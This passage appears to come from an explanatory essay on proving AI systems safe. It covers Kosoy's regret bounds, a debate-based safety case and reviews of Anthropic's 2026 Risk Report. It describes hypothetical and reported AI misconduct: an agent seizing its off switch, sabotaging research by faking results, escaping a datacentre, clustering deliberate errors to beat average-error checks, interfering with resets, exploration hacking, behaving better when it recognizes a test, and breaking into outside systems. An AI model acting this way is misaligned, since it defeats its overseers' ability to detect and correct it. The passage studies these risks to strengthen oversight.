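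In Kosoy's Hippocratic procedure, the AI predicts what the user would do next and how the user would later rate their chances of success. Byrnes agrees that if both predictions are accurate enough, the AI's output is no more dangerous than the user's own work, and that small errors wouldn't change that. But he doubts anyone can prove that an AI capable enough to be useful is that accurate. To predict that the user is about to type a new idea about AI alignment, for example, the AI must already have had the idea and worked out where it leads.

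According to Byrnes, an AI can do this only if it learns by trial and error which lines of thought are fruitful, sets itself subgoals and plans how to understand more. An AI like that might work out that controlling its off switch would help it keep learning. A regret bound would then hold only for versions of the AI with some feature that prevents this, so the proof would have to address the danger explicitly. He points out that human brains learn in this goal-directed way and that deep neural networks may too.

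Kosoy answers with the comparison to cryptography described earlier, and says she is describing a requirement for algorithms rather than a particular kind of algorithm. She agrees that a capable AI has to learn how to think, and is trying to include this in her theory. In her theory, the danger Byrnes describes appears as malign hypotheses in the prior, which predict well until a wrong prediction would do damage. She also uses the list of known failures to check whether she has accidentally assumed a problem away.

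The two disagree more about whether anyone can prove a regret bound than about what would follow from one. Kosoy's reasoning is sound if the objective penalizes resistance heavily enough, but nobody has a suitable bound for the neural networks in use now. She expects deep learning agents to have vanishing regret relative to some natural prior as their planning horizon grows, but says nobody yet knows how to describe that prior or how fast the regret vanishes. Without that rate, ε and therefore ε/K can't be calculated for any actual horizon.

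Kosoy's guarantees apply only to the AI's intended output, such as the keystrokes it sends. They would not cover an AI that exploited a bug in the operating system to reach its off switch. To address this, she suggests running the AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it, but this is extremely slow.

### A safety case based on average error

A *safety case* sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system will be safe where its developers plan to use it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. It is a sketch because much of the evidence it calls for doesn't exist yet.

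The developers train the agent through debate. One AI breaks an answer into smaller claims, another estimates how likely each is to be true, and a model trained to imitate human judges decides which AI did better. The developers then put the agent in a datacentre with no outside connection. It works for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, after which they reset the datacentre. The developers also use debates to check the agent's actions while it works, and they keep retraining it on the results.

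The argument has four steps:

1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play.
2. Debaters who play that well give wrong answers in at most a small share ε′ of cases.
3. Continued retraining keeps the share below a slightly higher figure, ε, while the agent is in use.
4. An agent with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The benchmark is an agent that always answers correctly. The worlds cover research questions that don't involve value judgments and three ways of doing harm: false papers, malicious code in the output, and escape from the datacentre. The time span is one run between resets. The cut-off is Z, the smallest number of bad actions that could achieve sabotage. The criterion is therefore average error, which is enough only in a low-stakes setting, where no small number of decisions matters much.

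The same average error rate can imply very different risks of sabotage, depending on how the errors cluster. Suppose a run has 10,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1% and sabotage takes 50 errors. The agent then makes an average of 10 errors per run. If the errors are independent, the chance of 50 in one run is less than one in $10^{18}$. But Buhl and colleagues assume that the remaining errors may be deliberate and as harmful as possible, and a deliberately harmful agent could concentrate its errors in some runs. If it made 50 errors in every fifth run and none in the others, it would have the same average and sabotage 20% of its runs. An average of 10 errors per run allows no higher rate, because each sabotaged run needs 50.

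If the 0.1% limit holds within every run, the agent can make at most 10 errors per run, so it can't succeed. The developers therefore need evidence about the error rate in each run. They also have to keep the runs separate, since an agent that could coordinate across five runs could combine up to 50 errors. Buhl and colleagues recognize this danger, and add that an agent might interfere with the resets.

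They also give a version in terms of regret, which is at most proportional to

$$\rho k\sqrt{T}+\rho\varepsilon' T$$

The first term is Christiano's bound for low-stakes settings, where ρ is the largest loss from one decision and k is the number of decisions before retraining. The second term covers the errors that debate doesn't catch. Ignoring constants, if ρ is 1, k is 10 and ε′ is 0.1%, the two terms are equal at 100 million decisions. After that the second term is larger, and the bound on average regret never falls below 0.001 points per decision. The guarantee is therefore weaker than the no-regret standard, because debate misses some errors and retraining preserves them.

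The least certain assumption concerns what the agent tries during training. A debater might avoid a strong counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about, so training would never reward that argument. Researchers call this *exploration hacking*, and Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule it out. Other assumptions are that a debater can't win with an argument whose flaw neither side can find in a reasonable time, and that the judges have no serious shared biases. Judges' random mistakes cancel out over many debates, but the agent learns to exploit a shared bias. Buhl and colleagues conclude that nobody could make a strong case of this kind with the techniques available in 2025.

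The list of possible harms is an assumption too. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases because they mostly justify a system after its developers have built it. In older safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards.

A high-stakes setting, where a single bad action could be disastrous, would require a different criterion. An agent that takes 10,000 actions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being bad, will almost certainly take at least one bad action. To keep the total risk to 1%, the developers would have to lower the error rate to one in a million. Retraining wouldn't help, because it comes after the damage. Buhl and colleagues suggest using debate to screen possible actions before the agent takes one. They also hope that the judges miss severe errors less often than trivial ones. Tests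 of this would have to record how harmful each missed error was, as well as how many there were.

### Anthropic's claim that the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the risk that misalignment in the AI developer's own models leads to catastrophic harm. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the rating rose from "very low" in the previous report to "low". The criterion is a limit on the probability of catastrophe, expressed as a word instead of a number. The claim concerns the total risk, so it has no benchmark for comparison. It covers only the models Anthropic had by July 15, 2026.

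Anthropic combines several judgments in its argument. It thinks its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. It also thinks undetected, severe misalignment that affects a model's behavior everywhere is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist.

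Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of strong covert capabilities is 10%, the chance of hidden misalignment is 5%, and the safeguards would fail 40% of the time. If the three are independent, the risk is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.4, or 0.2%. But a more capable model might also be better at hiding its goals and getting past safeguards. If all three problems tend to occur together, the risk could be as high as 5%. A safety claim made in words alone could describe either risk.

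Other steps in the argument conclude that the expected harm from certain kinds of misalignment is low. Harm can't be negative, so the simple conversion works here without a benchmark. The chance of a catastrophe is at most the expected harm divided by the smallest harm that counts as a catastrophe. A reader needs figures for both to calculate this bound.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the claim for METR, a group that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of alignment training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". In the invented numbers, a reader who trusts only the judgment about capabilities has a limit of 10% instead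 of 0.2%, and that limit weakens as models become more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

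They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. METR (2026) had raised a similar concern in March about an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR mainly disagreed about how sensitive the alignment tests were, since a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual.

Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems. That scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million for the model Claude to review, and the search found the same four cases and no others as serious. Finding all four is some evidence that the search works, but a search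 that misses half of all such cases would still find all four one time in 16.

A low risk of harm is also a different criterion from a limit on capabilities, because a model can exceed the limit while other things still prevent the harm. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more non-public data, agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

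The conclusion can also be right when the evidence for it is inadequate. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, considers this an industry-wide problem. Companies rarely make structured claims that outsiders could verify or disprove, and there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Good results on alignment benchmarks may show only that a model learned in training to do well on them.

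A stronger claim would need a numerical limit, a stated period and tests with a known detection rate. Researchers can estimate that rate by deliberately training misaligned models and counting how many fail the tests. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned before testing, and that aligned models always pass the tests.

| Share of misaligned models the tests catch | Chance that a model that passes is misaligned |
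|---|---|
| 30% | 7.2% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

To show with 95% confidence that the tests catch at least 99% of misaligned models, researchers would have to test about 300 independently trained ones without missing any. Even then, the result would apply to misalignment that researchers created on purpose, which may be easier to find than misalignment that arises by accident.
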